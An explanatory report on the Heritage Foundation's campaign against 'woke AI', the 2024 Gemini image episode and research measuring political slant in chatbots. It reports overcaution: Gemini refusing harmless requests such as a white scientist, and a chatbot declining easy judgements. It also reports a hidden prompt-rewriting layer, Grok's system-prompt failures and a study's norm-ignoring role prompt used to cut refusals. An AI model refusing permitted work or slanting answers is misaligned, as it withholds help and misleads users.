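# The Heritage Foundation on "woke AI" and political bias in AI models

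## The Heritage Foundation and how AI models acquire political leanings

Writers at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, argue that leading AI models have a progressive bias and that the companies developing them put it there. They want AI to be ideologically neutral, favouring no political doctrine over another.

Most of the argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Critics call a model "woke AI" when they think it favours progressive views on race, sex, climate and similar issues. The Mashable article *What is Woke AI?* (2025) recounts that "woke" began among Black Americans as a term for awareness of racial injustice, and that many conservatives now use it as an insult. In early 2025, Daniel Cochrane and Autumn Dorsey,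 both then at Heritage, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *‘Green computing’ and woke AI is a gift to China* that some governments and technology companies were building "social justice" and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) into AI and calling it safety. DEI policies aim to widen the representation of disadvantaged groups and treat them fairly.

### Heritage and the people who handle AI there

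Heritage dates from 1973 and has worked mainly through Republican administrations. Since 1980 it has published a policy manual, the *Mandate for Leadership*, roughly every four years for the next Republican president. The journalist Elisabeth Zerofsky writes in *What the Crackup of the Heritage Foundation Says About the Post-Trump Right* (2026) that Ronald Reagan used the first one as a script. The best-known successor is Project 2025, which Heritage presented in 2023 and which Donald Trump disowned during his 2024 campaign. His new administration kept Heritage at a distance, although by Heritage's count 290 of its alumni work in the government.

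Heritage's president, Kevin Roberts, told Zerofsky that the administration had carried out about 750 of Project 2025's roughly 1,900 recommendations. When she questioned the claim, he acknowledged that other people may have had the same ideas. Likewise, agreement between Heritage and the White House on AI policy does not by itself show that the White House got its ideas from Heritage.

Only a handful of people have worked on AI at Heritage, and most of them have left. Kara Frederick, who had helped create and lead a counterterrorism analysis programme at Facebook, joined in April 2021, when Heritage was expanding its technology team to deal with "Big Tech censorship" and Chinese cyber activity (Heritage Foundation, 2021). She later directed its Tech Policy Center. Jake Denton was a research associate there until February 2025, when the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection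 and competition agency, made him its chief technology officer (*FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief*, Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2025). Heritage's page on Cochrane now lists him as a former senior research associate.

By July 2025 the unit was called the Center for Technology and the Human Person, with Wesley Hodges as acting director. In March 2026 Dean Ball, previously a senior adviser on AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, joined Heritage as a visiting fellow. Bret Swanson became the center's director on 1 June 2026. He had founded a technology research firm and spent ten years as a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank.

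### Whose view a Heritage text gives

The Heritage Foundation states its institutional positions in news releases. In a July 2025 release, Heritage praised the White House's AI Action Plan, and Hodges singled out the plan's position that American AI must be "free of ideological bias". A signed commentary presents its author's own argument, published with the author's Heritage title. A commentary by the foundation's president carries more weight, but it is still a signed opinion.

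Heritage's longer policy papers, such as *Technology and the Human Person* (Swanson and Richards, 2026), carry a disclaimer that they do not necessarily reflect the foundation's views. Staff make a similar disclaimer when testifying before Congress. Frederick (2021), in *Holding Big Tech Accountable*, told a House subcommittee that her views were her own, and her colleague Mike Gonzalez (2026) used almost the same wording in testimony on DEI nearly five years later. The disclaimer is routine and does not signal that an author disagrees with the foundation, but it does mean that one paper cannot establish what Heritage as a whole believes.

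It matters whether Heritage staff are speaking for the foundation or for themselves. Before the 2024 primaries, Frederick gave a group of senators a written statement on AI and elections in what she called her "personal capacity", drawing much of it from her work at an earlier employer. "Technology is not neutral," she wrote, urging the United States to offer democratic alternatives to Chinese AI. In July 2024 she told a conservative conference that the right needed an "affirmative vision for AI" with American values in it, as Pero (2024) reported in *Some ‘Affirmative’ Conservative Solutions to Big Tech Dangers*. These remarks fit poorly with a demand for AI that favours no doctrine, so a reader who attributes everything Heritage staff write or say to the foundation will conclude that it wants both.

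Heritage launched the news site *The Daily Signal* in 2014. In *Independent and Ambitious*, its executive editor, Robert Bluey (2024), declared the site independent on 3 June 2024, with its own board, and said that it would finish separating from Heritage within about a month. Heritage therefore still owned the site on 1 March 2024, when the site published Jarrett Stepman's *Google’s Woke Gemini AI Underscores Threat of Big Tech Information Gatekeepers*, a signed column about the images produced by Google's Gemini. Heritage staff kept writing for the site after the split. Frederick's contributor page, for example, lists an opinion piece written with Cochrane from the eve of the 2024 election.

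The Federalist Society, a conservative legal network, held a November 2024 panel on "woke AI" that is often linked to Heritage. Mashable's article credits Heritage with the panel, which featured Curt Levey, president of the Committee for Justice, but both the Federalist Society and Levey's organisation list it as a Federalist Society event.

### Where a slant can enter a model

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and a political slant can enter at any of them. A slant is a measurable tendency to favour one side when answering questions such as "Should voters have to show photo identification?"

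The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. If the collection holds three articles arguing that identification laws keep poor citizens from voting for every one arguing that they prevent fraud, the model will treat the first argument as the more likely continuation of a passage on the subject. Its answer will then tend to start there, even if nobody intended it to. Chirag Agrawal, an engineer who works on AI alignment and safety, told Built In, for *Is Your Chatbot Really ‘Woke’?*, that models reflect consensus and do not decide what is true. At the Federalist Society panel, Levey said that developers' own leanings could also affect this stage. Engineers have to choose the data, he said, and many of them live in liberal places such as the San Francisco Bay Area, so they may choose with a bias they are unaware of.

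A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers fine-tune it to do so. They show it sample answers, ask people to rate competing drafts, and adjust it to produce more of what the raters liked. If one draft calls a voter identification rule voter suppression, another calls it a sensible safeguard, and the raters keep preferring the first, the model will drift that way on this question and probably on related ones. Raters who reward balance will push it towards listing arguments on each side.

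A model's political leanings depend heavily on the written guidance behind the ratings. An article in City Journal, a conservative magazine, argues that every AI company has built an ideological formula into its "constitution" or alignment principles, and that the only open question is which values its programmers select. This supports the charge that developers shape a model's politics. It also complicates the demand for neutrality, because an instruction to give both sides equal space also reflects a value someone selected.

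The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer gives the model ahead of the user's question, comes later and is much easier to change. If the developer tells the model to set out the main positions on contested issues and take none, it might answer the identification question with two even paragraphs. If the developer tells it to distrust established news organisations, the same model may play down reports of eligible voters turned away. Neither instruction requires retraining, and the developer can reverse it the same afternoon. A system prompt can push a model in any political direction, and it can go badly wrong. Mashable's article cites Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which kept returning to the subject of "white genocide" in South Africa and later called itself "Mecha Hitler".

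Finally, developers can place a filter between the model and the user. A filter that blocks everything about elections would replace the answer on voter identification with a refusal. That would be unhelpful but favour neither side. A filter would be slanted if it let through an essay against identification laws but blocked one in favour of them.

Many early complaints about ChatGPT concerned lopsided refusals of this kind. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI had restricted the chatbot's responses to keep out hateful or otherwise inappropriate content, and that critics took the restrictions for political bias. In February 2023, the Washington Free Beacon's *If It Ain't Woke, Fix It* reported that ChatGPT would write a poem admiring Joe Biden but not one admiring Trump, and that it declined to argue in favour of fossil fuels. These were single exchanges, and a chatbot can answer the same request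 differently on another try. Users also could not tell whether a refusal came from a filter or from fine-tuning.

That uncertainty matters for Heritage's claim, which concerns the cause of the bias as well as its effect. Somebody has to write a system prompt, so a partisan instruction in one would be good evidence of intent. But a tilt that the model picked up from its pretraining text might surprise its developers. Either could produce the same one-sided answer about voter identification, so the answer alone would not show which was responsible.

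### The earlier campaign against "Big Tech"

Heritage began accusing technology companies of political bias shortly before ChatGPT was released. In December 2020 it published a paper defending the consumer welfare standard, the principle that competition law should focus on whether consumers are worse off. In *The empty conservative panic over Big Tech*, a columnist for The Week describes coming across that paper in early 2022 and being puzzled that it didn't attack the companies, before he found its replacement.

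*Combating Big Tech's Totalitarianism* (Frederick, 2022) was the replacement. Frederick wrote that "leftist ideology" had captured too many of the country's gatekeepers of information, and that technology companies were using their power to serve it. She proposed antitrust investigations and regular reports to the Federal Trade Commission on how algorithms affect users. She also wanted companies that censor on the basis of political views to lose the protection of Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. If a firm claimed to be neutral between viewpoints, she wanted its directors and managers to sign a personal statement saying so.

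In a passage that resembles the later argument about AI, Frederick wrote that companies hide behind their algorithms to justify censorship, even though programmers and other staff dictate how those algorithms work.

Four days after the report came out, Roberts (2022), in *It's Time To Win the War Against Big Tech*, blamed the companies' abuses on a "merger of Big Tech and woke ideology". The commentary, which first ran in the *Sacramento Bee*, repeated two of Frederick's figures, including the claim that Twitter had suspended Trump supporters 21 times as often as supporters of Hillary Clinton.

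Matthew Feeney and Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that the data behind that figure consisted of 22 prominent accounts that Twitter had suspended and whose owners had expressed a preference in the 2016 election, 21 for Trump and one for Clinton. The 21, whom Frederick's report classed as "conservative", included the white supremacist Richard Spencer, the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke and the American Nazi Party. Roberts's wording has a further problem, because a count of suspended accounts doesn't give a rate of suspension without the number of prominent supporters each candidate had on Twitter. It also doesn't show unfairness unless the two groups were posting comparable things.

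Some of Frederick's other evidence is better. She cited leaked documents, obtained by the *Wall Street Journal*, in which Facebook's researchers estimated that the right-wing site Breitbart would gain 20 per cent more traffic if the company switched off two internal tools. Facebook was assessing its own product, but the estimate doesn't show why the company built the tools.

Feeney and Bourne also objected to the remedies. They argued that the First Amendment restrains the government, and that a private company does not violate anyone's freedom of speech by removing a post. They added that a fact-checking label on a tweet is Twitter's own speech.

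The point about labels applies more strongly to chatbots, because a chatbot's answers are written by the company's own product. The social media complaint was about companies removing what other people had written. The libertarian Cato Institute (2024) later predicted that fights over what AI may generate would outgrow those over social media. It largely agreed with conservatives about Gemini, accepting that the model had shown "clear ideological requirements in its coding". But it rejected regulation, arguing that dissatisfied users could go elsewhere and that government mandates were the greater danger to expression through AI.

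### The 2023 objections to Biden's orders on equity

On 16 February 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14091 on racial equity, giving critics of "woke AI" a government policy to attack. The order required federal agencies to design, develop, acquire and use AI "in a manner that advances equity", according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Executive Order on Equitable Data and Algorithmic Discrimination in AI* (2023). It also required them to prevent and remedy algorithmic discrimination. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2023), welcomed this provision as part of a wider effort on civil rights. The *Washington Free Beacon* saw the order as a plan to program a "woke agenda" into machines, and printed its ChatGPT examples as a warning of the result.

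The two sides were largely talking about different systems. At the 2024 panel, Levey said the left worries mainly about AI that discriminates against minorities in decisions on hiring, lending or bail, while the right worries about chatbots that are biased against conservative views. Biden's supporters had the first kind of AI in mind, but the phrase about advancing equity did not specify a type, so a suspicious reader could fairly ask what it would require of a chatbot that an agency bought.

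Biden signed a broader order on AI on 30 October 2023, with a section headed "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights". That section, as quoted in Campus Reform's *Biden admin's new AI executive order prioritizes DEI*, relied heavily on existing law. It told the Attorney General to coordinate enforcement of laws that already applied to AI and called a meeting of federal civil rights officials on algorithmic discrimination. Christopher Rufo of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, objected on social media that AI companies would now have to ensure their products advanced equity. Maya Wiley, who leads a coalition of civil rights groups, wanted Congress to go further and pass legislation, according to the Washington Examiner's *What Biden’s artificial intelligence executive order does on equity and diversity*.

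Heritage had little part in this quarrel. A 2023 Fox News opinion piece accused Biden of ordering DEI training for AI so that its results would be "woke approved". The piece should not count as Denton's or Heritage's, though his name appears on the page in a video caption. Frederick and Denton did publish a commentary on AI that October, *The U.S., Not China, Should Take the Lead on AI*, which is listed on both of their Heritage pages. It came out four months before the Gemini images.

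## Heritage's case, from Google's Gemini images to a general charge of bias

Google added an image generator to its chatbot in early February 2024, at about the time it renamed the chatbot from Bard to Gemini. Within three weeks, Google had turned off the generator's ability to produce pictures of people. Heritage's writers were still using the episode as an example a year later.

### The images and Google's apology

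The controversy started on X, where a popular account called End Wokeness posted Gemini's pictures of "America's Founding Fathers", "Vikings" and "the Pope". None of the people in them were white, and at least one pope was a woman, according to *The Great Black Pope and Asian Nazi Debacle of 2024* (Brown, 2024), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Gemini also depicted German soldiers of the 1940s as black and Asian.

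Google first responded on 21 February, writing on X that generating a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" because people around the world use Gemini, but that Gemini was "missing the mark here", as quoted in AllSides' *Google pauses Gemini AI image generator after it created inaccurate historical pictures*. On 22 February, Google paused the generation of all images of people.

A day later, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan apologized and described two technical faults in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned the feature to show people of various ethnicities when a user asked for football players or someone walking a dog. But the tuning did not exempt requests where a range was plainly wrong, so Gemini also showed Vikings of various ethnicities. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended,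 and it refused some harmless requests because it mistook them for sensitive ones. Raghavan wrote that anyone who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and that this was "completely unacceptable", Michigan Public (2024) reported. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, said that Google had applied a "well-intended feature" too bluntly, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024). Google's co-founder Sergey Brin mostly blamed a lack of thorough testing, Fortune (2024) reported.

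So Google never denied that it had deliberately told Gemini to show a variety of people. It denied wanting the results.

### Stepman's tests and what he inferred from them

Jarrett Stepman did not believe the denial. His column of 1 March 2024 in *The Daily Signal*, which Heritage still owned, included several tests he had run himself. When he asked Gemini for diverse Zulu warriors, it showed only black men and women, and explained that the Zulus came from a generally homogeneous culture and that it lacked racially diverse examples. Gemini had, however, made Vikings racially diverse without being asked to.

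This is the best of Stepman's tests. An instruction to vary the people in every image would have varied the Zulus too, especially when the user requested it. Whatever Google had done to Gemini affected some groups and not others, and Raghavan's explanation doesn't account for that or for the pattern of refusals. The Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, found that Gemini would not draw a white scientist but would draw black, Hispanic and Asian ones, according to *Laura Ingraham Pans Google After Chatbot Failures Cost Google $90 Billion* (2024) on NewsBusters, the center's own site. A model that was merely overcautious about race would have refused all of these requests.

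The other tests are weaker. Stepman asked Gemini for the first legal emancipation in the New World, and it answered Haiti in 1801. When he brought up Vermont, which prohibited adult slavery in 1777, Gemini agreed with him. A single poor answer about a date is little evidence of political bias, and chatbots often agree with users who push back.

Gemini also refused to generate an image of China without communism, saying that China was historically tied to it, but readily generated one of the United States under communism. Stepman concluded that Google had a "China problem". Brown reports that Gemini similarly refused to generate an image of the Tiananmen Square massacre, saying that pictures of real violence can upset people. The Chinese government would probably welcome both refusals, but general caution about sensitive subjects could also explain them, and neither has much to do with DEI.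 Stepman reported no repeated trials for any of his tests, so they show that Gemini could behave inconsistently but not how often it did.

He concluded from these exchanges that Google had "programmed and designed" Gemini to act this way and that talk of a technical glitch was nonsense. He wrote that the bias belonged to the people controlling the AI, not to the AI itself. As evidence, he cited remarks about "white privilege" and "systemic racism" that one of the project's leaders had reportedly made online, and Google's 2017 dismissal of James Damore, an engineer who had called the company an ideological echo chamber in an internal memo. This evidence about Google's culture makes a progressive instruction more likely, but it doesn't show how the image tool worked or what its builders expected when a user asked for Vikings.

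Google handles about 90 per cent of the world's searches, and Stepman's larger fear was that joining Gemini to the search engine would let the company decide what people learn and quietly remove whatever contradicts it. He was almost glad that the launch had gone so badly, because he expected Google to make its "social engineering" stealthier next time. The worry about concentrated power is reasonable whatever one thinks of Gemini's images of Vikings. The prediction about stealth is harder to assess, because Stepman took visible bias as proof of intent and would take its later absence as proof of concealment.

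Heritage's own technology staff had reached the same conclusion a few days earlier. On 26 February Frederick appeared on Fox News after the host had shown old posts by Jack Krawczyk, a senior product director for Gemini. "This is not an accident," she said, in remarks quoted by NewsBusters. "Technology is not neutral, it reflects the biases implicit in Jack's tweets". George Mason University's *Kara Frederick in the News* lists her Fox Business interview from the next day under the heading "Google's 'woke' culture is driving its AI code". In her quoted remarks Frederick, like Stepman, attributed the product's behaviour to the beliefs of Google's employees without explaining how those beliefs affected it.

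### A deliberate instruction with unwanted results

The most detailed account of that mechanism came from Pirate Wires, a technology publication with a strong dislike of Google's diversity policies. *Google's Culture of Fear*, by its writer Solana, reported, citing anonymous employees, that Gemini sent a user's request to a smaller language model before it reached the image generator. This smaller model was used only to rewrite requests for diversity. Google had trained it on examples that another model wrote using several pages of diversity guidance. Without the user's knowledge, a request for an auto mechanic would become requests for an Asian mechanic in overalls, an African American woman holding a wrench and a Native American mechanic in a hard hat. The image generator then checked these requests against the safety rules, drew the pictures and checked them again.

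This account calls for some caution because it relies on anonymous sources in a hostile outlet, and Raghavan mentioned no rewriting model. But an article with the opposite politics makes much the same guess. Although the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* dismisses the idea of a "woke conspiracy", it treats the pictures as a strong hint that Google was altering users' prompts. It says that companies do this because retraining a model on better data is often impractical, and that the resulting fixes are "extremely brittle".

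If Google did work this way, Stepman's word "designed" and Google's account of a failed correction are both partly right. Somebody wrote the diversity guidance and wanted ethnically varied mechanics, but almost certainly didn't want ethnically varied Nazis. Neither Stepman nor Frederick suggested what progressive purpose a black soldier in a 1940s German uniform would serve. A model that adds ethnicities to "auto mechanic" will also add them to "German soldier" unless someone has taught it to treat the two differently.

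This account also explains the Zulus, since a correction for too many white faces would change pictures of Vikings but not of Zulus. Brown quotes the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who thought Google had overcorrected technology "that used to skew racist" and pointed to earlier Google image searches in which "beautiful skin" and "professional hairstyles" brought up mostly white people. A City Journal article on the episode gives a similar reading of a paper by Google, saying that the company measured how far Gemini avoided stereotypical pictures of whites and men but apparently didn't measure whether the pictures were historically accurate. Stepman was therefore right that the rule was one-sided, but this doesn't show that anyone at Google wanted to write white people out of history.

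The most damaging detail for Google is Solana's report that the Gemini team had heard warnings about "overdiversification" before the launch. If so, Google can't fairly call the result a surprise. But Solana found a company where nobody was in charge and employees were afraid to object, not one carrying out a plan. He thought its "woke lunacy" was a symptom of those problems.

Other commentators disagreed over whether the images were "deliberate". Stewart Baker called them deliberate in his podcast episode *Google’s Gemini Tells Us Exactly What’s Wrong with Silicon Valley* (2024). In *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024), former employees blamed a culture that valued DEI above excellence. In an essay for Time, Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, blamed an "inexpert strategy". The former employees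 and Mitchell may both be right, since an inexpert team in a company devoted to DEI could have produced these images. The instruction to diversify was deliberate, but Baker's claim is much less plausible for the images that resulted.

### From one product to a contest with China

Jim Jordan, the Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, soon asked Google's parent company for documents on Gemini's inputs and content moderation, and Montana's Republican attorney general also sought internal documents. In June 2024 three Republican senators, including JD Vance, wrote to Pichai alleging that Gemini intentionally disregarded facts to fit "woke ideology", according to Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis, Lee and Vance Demand Answers from Google Over Woke Gemini AI* (2024). In February 2025 Vance, by then vice president, told an AI summit in Paris that AI must remain free from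 ideological bias.

Daniel Cochrane and Autumn Dorsey began their March 2025 commentary with that speech. Both were junior: Cochrane was a senior research associate at Heritage's technology center, and Dorsey was a member of the foundation's Young Leaders Program. Their commentary is an opinion piece, not a Heritage research paper, but it makes the general case more fully than any other Heritage text because it links the Gemini images to government policy, the accuracy of AI and national power.

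Cochrane and Dorsey's first claim is that DEI is entering AI under the name of safety. As evidence, they cite a 2024 report commissioned by the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body whose members include the European Union, France, Germany and the United States. The report, as quoted in the Washington Examiner piece, calls for "affirmative action across the AI ecosystem" so that AI represents the "diverse perspectives" of "historically marginalized groups". Cochrane and Dorsey write that this is "code for" designing models that censor their outputs for the sake of fairness and equity.

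The quotation doesn't mention censorship, which is Heritage's interpretation. Affirmative action ordinarily concerns who gets a job, a place or a say in decisions, and a call to bring more groups into the making of AI could be met by hiring people, funding researchers or consulting communities. "Ecosystem" could also cover training data and model behaviour, so Heritage's reading isn't impossible. But a recommendation in a commissioned report isn't government policy, much less something a company has done to a chatbot.

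Better evidence for the claim was available. The City Journal article describes a section of Google's own paper on avoiding "representational harms", meaning pictures that reinforce stereotypes. That comes much closer to showing a developer building a view of social justice into a product as a safety measure. The article also accuses governments of collusion, because Google's paper mentioned consulting groups on topics listed in White House commitments, President Biden's 2023 order on AI and the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety signed in Britain. This is weak evidence that governments wanted the pictures, though it does suggest that official priorities reached the developers.

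Cochrane and Dorsey next argue that censoring a model for political reasons makes it less truthful and less useful. Their examples are images of black Nazis and women popes, and comparisons of Elon Musk to Hitler. They are clearly right about the images, since an adjustment meant to make Gemini fairer led it to misrepresent who the popes were. But all three examples match Gemini's failures of early 2024, and one product's failures in a single month are not enough to support a general rule.

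The Musk example may also complicate Heritage's case, because a badly made demand for neutrality could produce more answers of this kind. Econlib's *AI Bots Parrot Dominant Opinions and Biases* reproduces a passage from *The Economist* reporting that a user asked whether Musk's tweeting of memes had done more harm than Hitler, and Gemini answered that it was "difficult to say". Gemini's mistake was to refuse an easy judgement, which a chatbot might do if its developers had trained it too hard to avoid taking sides.

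Lastly, Cochrane and Dorsey argue that Western companies lose an advantage over their Chinese rivals, and move closer to their level, if they censor AI for progressive reasons. Chinese law, they write, requires companies to build models that reflect Communist Party propaganda, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, censored subjects such as Tiananmen Square and the oppression of the Uyghurs. Western companies don't have to do this, which in their view gives them the "freedom to build AI that tells the truth."

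DeepSeek is an awkward example for this purpose. The commentary itself says that R1 roughly matched o1, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, while carrying all the censorship that Beijing required. Censorship evidently hadn't stopped DeepSeek from catching up. Chinese developers might have moved faster without it, and the commentary does say that censorship "may" slow development. But a model that gives useless answers about Tiananmen Square can still be excellent at mathematics, and so can one that produces historically inaccurate images of popes. The effect on the race with China depends on whether political adjustments damage a model's general abilities, and the commentary gives no evidence that they do.

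The argument holds up better in moral terms. A country that criticises Beijing for making AI conform to a doctrine is in a weaker position if its own companies do something similar. The similarity is limited, though, because Google chose its diversity tuning and withdrew the feature within days, after critics mocked it publicly, while a Chinese developer that let its model speak freely about Tiananmen would be breaking the law.

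About a fifth of the commentary is about energy. Cochrane and Dorsey object to "green computing", the effort to cut the technology industry's carbon emissions, because they think it will leave Western AI short of electricity. The rivalry with China connects this objection to the one about "woke AI", because they present any social goal in AI policy as helping China.

### American values and neutrality

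Frederick had drawn a different lesson from the same rivalry in her July 2024 speech to the National Conservatism Conference. She wanted American developers to build "genuine American values" into AI and offer it to the rest of the world as "a bulwark" against Chinese models that integrate "core socialist values", The Daily Signal reported. She said people can and should "bend the machines to our will".

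Whether this is compatible with neutrality depends on which values are meant. Frederick named transparency and self-government, and proposed a digital bill of rights to protect families' and individuals' freedom to use computing as they see fit. A developer could honour all of that by publishing its instructions to the model and letting users change them. The chatbot would then support an open society without taking sides on abortion or taxes, much as a public library does. If American values also include a particular view of the family, religion or the country's past, the chatbot would be promoting a doctrine, and progressives who consider themselves good Americans will object to it.

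If technology always reflects the people who make it, as she told Fox News when discussing Gemini, then no developer can build a neutral model, and developers can only choose between sets of values. On that view, Google's fault was choosing the wrong ones. Cochrane and Dorsey have the same problem. They endorse Vance's call for AI free of ideological bias, but a few paragraphs later they ask for AI driven by "American innovation and values".

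Dan Schneider of the Media Research Center stated his order of preference more openly. If Google won't be objective, he asked in NewsBusters' *Exposing Gemini*, shouldn't its AI "at least be pro-America?" His group's complaints included Gemini's refusal to say that Americans should celebrate the Fourth of July. Schneider doesn't speak for Heritage, but he distinguishes between neutrality and patriotism, two goals that Heritage's writers have tended to conflate.

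### Competing models in place of a neutral one

The June 2026 Heritage paper by Swanson and Jay Richards, a Heritage vice president, mostly avoids this problem by asking for competition among AIs instead. The paper surveys the whole field, from data centers to gene editing, with only a few sentences on political bias. Swanson and Richards expect activists and political parties to try to manipulate AI platforms, and they cite Wikipedia as a good source of information that politics "infected". "Multiple, competitive AIs", they write, can help to avert "a woke AI monopoly" and make it easier to check where information comes from.

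The paper's tone is very different from Stepman's. It warns conservatives against both "screeds against 'Big Tech'" and cheerleading, and it advises policymakers to understand the technology before acting. Its remedy, competition, is not new. Brown and the City Journal article had both looked to competition in 2024, and both quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who compared a variety of AI systems to a varied press. A varied press doesn't require any newspaper to be neutral, and under this approach a progressive chatbot would be as legitimate as a conservative one, provided that users could choose between them.

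Besides choice, Swanson and Richards call for "mechanisms and incentives" that reward truthful AI and punish deceitful AI, but they do not say who would judge which is which. Customers could do it by leaving a chatbot that misleads them, which would fit the rest of the paper. A government agency could also do it, but it would need an official view of the truth on disputed questions. The paper's passage on censorship, which accuses governments and technology companies of suppressing dissent in the name of fighting "misinformation", is a strong argument against giving an agency such a view.

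Competition also has to offer real alternatives. Stepman doubted that anyone could easily replace Google's search engine, and Google can put its own chatbot in front of its many users even if a better one exists. If rival developers train their models on similar text and hire people with similar views to rate the answers, a user who leaves one progressive chatbot may end up with another.

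## Whether AI models lean left, and why

Heritage's writers argue mostly from examples, such as the Gemini images and a few chatbot answers. The measurements that can test their claims come from outside Heritage, including from university researchers and other conservative think tanks. The Daily Signal, for instance, reprinted a RealClearScience article about research by David Rozado, who has been testing the politics of chatbots since 2023.

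### Measuring the slant

Early researchers usually gave chatbots a political quiz. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes one, the Political Compass Test, which asks how far the respondent agrees with 62 statements on subjects from globalisation to abortion. Such quizzes give a clear score but differ greatly from ordinary use. They force the model to pick an option, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about abortion gets several paragraphs, perhaps covering both sides.

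This objection has some merit. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) tested eleven models on questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, using 30 variations of the prompt. It found that the Political Compass Test exaggerated the slant of some models and that the wording of the prompt changed the results significantly. But the models fine-tuned to follow instructions still leaned considerably to the left.

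*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado 2025), a Manhattan Institute study, used four methods, only one of which relied on quizzes. Rozado had models write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and compared their vocabulary with that of Congress. Democrats, for example, say "gun violence" and "minimum wage" far more than Republicans do, while Republicans more often say "illegal immigrants" and "tax increases". He had another model, GPT-4o mini, label the recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and rate how favourable the comments were to 290 politicians, judges and journalists. Finally, he gave each model three quizzes, ten times each.

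The conversational models, which are the kind people use, leaned left on all four methods. Rozado checked his vocabulary measure on a million news articles, where it correlated strongly (0.80) with published ratings of each outlet's bias. He acknowledged that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may simply be more common in everyday English, which is a weakness of the measure. Using one chatbot to judge the politics of others is another weakness, since that chatbot may have a slant too.

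Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, used a narrower method but tested more models. They put questions from American opinion surveys to 43 models, 17 of them Chinese, and found that most leaned left or centre-left. The models had to choose from fixed answers, so the objection to quizzes applies here too. To reduce refusals, the researchers also used a second prompt that told each model to play a character who ignores the model's usual norms, and these answers may differ from what an ordinary user would see.

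The best response to the objection came from a study by Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth, described in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025). They asked 24 models from eight companies thirty political questions, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, and let the models answer in ordinary prose. Then 10,007 Americans compared the answers in pairs, making 180,126 judgments. On 18 of the questions, respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

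Democrats had no obvious reason to accuse chatbots of favouring their own side, so their agreement that the answers leaned left is strong evidence. But the study measured how people perceived the answers, and a reader may find an accurate answer slanted. Hall told Harrison that what users consider neutral may not always be factually correct.

These studies found a slant in the same direction but differed on which models were the most slanted. Rozado ranked two of Google's Gemini models as the most slanted of 20 and an early Grok as the second least. In the Stanford study, respondents rated Google's models the least slanted and those of xAI, Grok's developer, the second most. The two studies covered different model versions and used different methods, so a claim that one company's chatbot is "the most woke" should say when the chatbot was tested and how.

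Evidence from outside the United States is similar. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that matches voters with parties, and found that models favoured left-leaning parties. Larger models favoured them most strongly, although Peng and colleagues had found size to be a poor predictor. In Denmark, *Researchers* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) described the most popular chatbots as centrist or left of centre.

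In *AI Models Rate ‘Right’ Think Tanks Lower*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Pinto, Gailes and Chew (2025) had five companies' models score 26 American think tanks on 12 criteria. Centre-left institutes averaged 3.9 out of 5, left and centre-right ones averaged 3.4 each, and right-leaning ones came last, according to The American Spectator's *Artificial Intelligence Requires Human Understanding*. The right-leaning group included Heritage and the American Enterprise Institute. MRC Free Speech America (2025) reported that left-leaning institutes scored 4.4 on research quality and 3.8 on moral integrity, compared with 3 and 2.8 for right-leaning ones.

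A low score is evidence of bias only if the think tank deserved a higher one, and there is no neutral measure of that. The models may be repeating what newspapers and academics say about these institutes. Left and centre-right institutes tied, which suggests that models score institutes lower for being far from the centre as well as for being conservative.

The America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency*, a March 2026 brief by Matthew Burtell and Yusuf Mahmood, collects other people's tests of political slant in AI models. Fox News' *Researchers discover AI can influence opinions on politics* presented the slant as the institute's own finding. The brief's main figure, that 23 of 24 models leaned left on 11 quizzes, matches an earlier study by Rozado, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

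### The companies' own tests and the models of 2026

In October 2025 OpenAI published its own test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. It used 500 prompts on 100 topics, written from liberal, neutral and conservative points of view, and looked for five faults, such as giving opinions as the model's own or covering one side better than the other. OpenAI found about 30 per cent less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models, and some bias in fewer than 0.01 per cent of real ChatGPT answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says GPT-5 shows 30 percent less political bias than previous models*. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reported that a version of GPT-5 scored the answers. The 0.01 per cent figure is hard to interpret, because most people use ChatGPT for things unrelated to politics.

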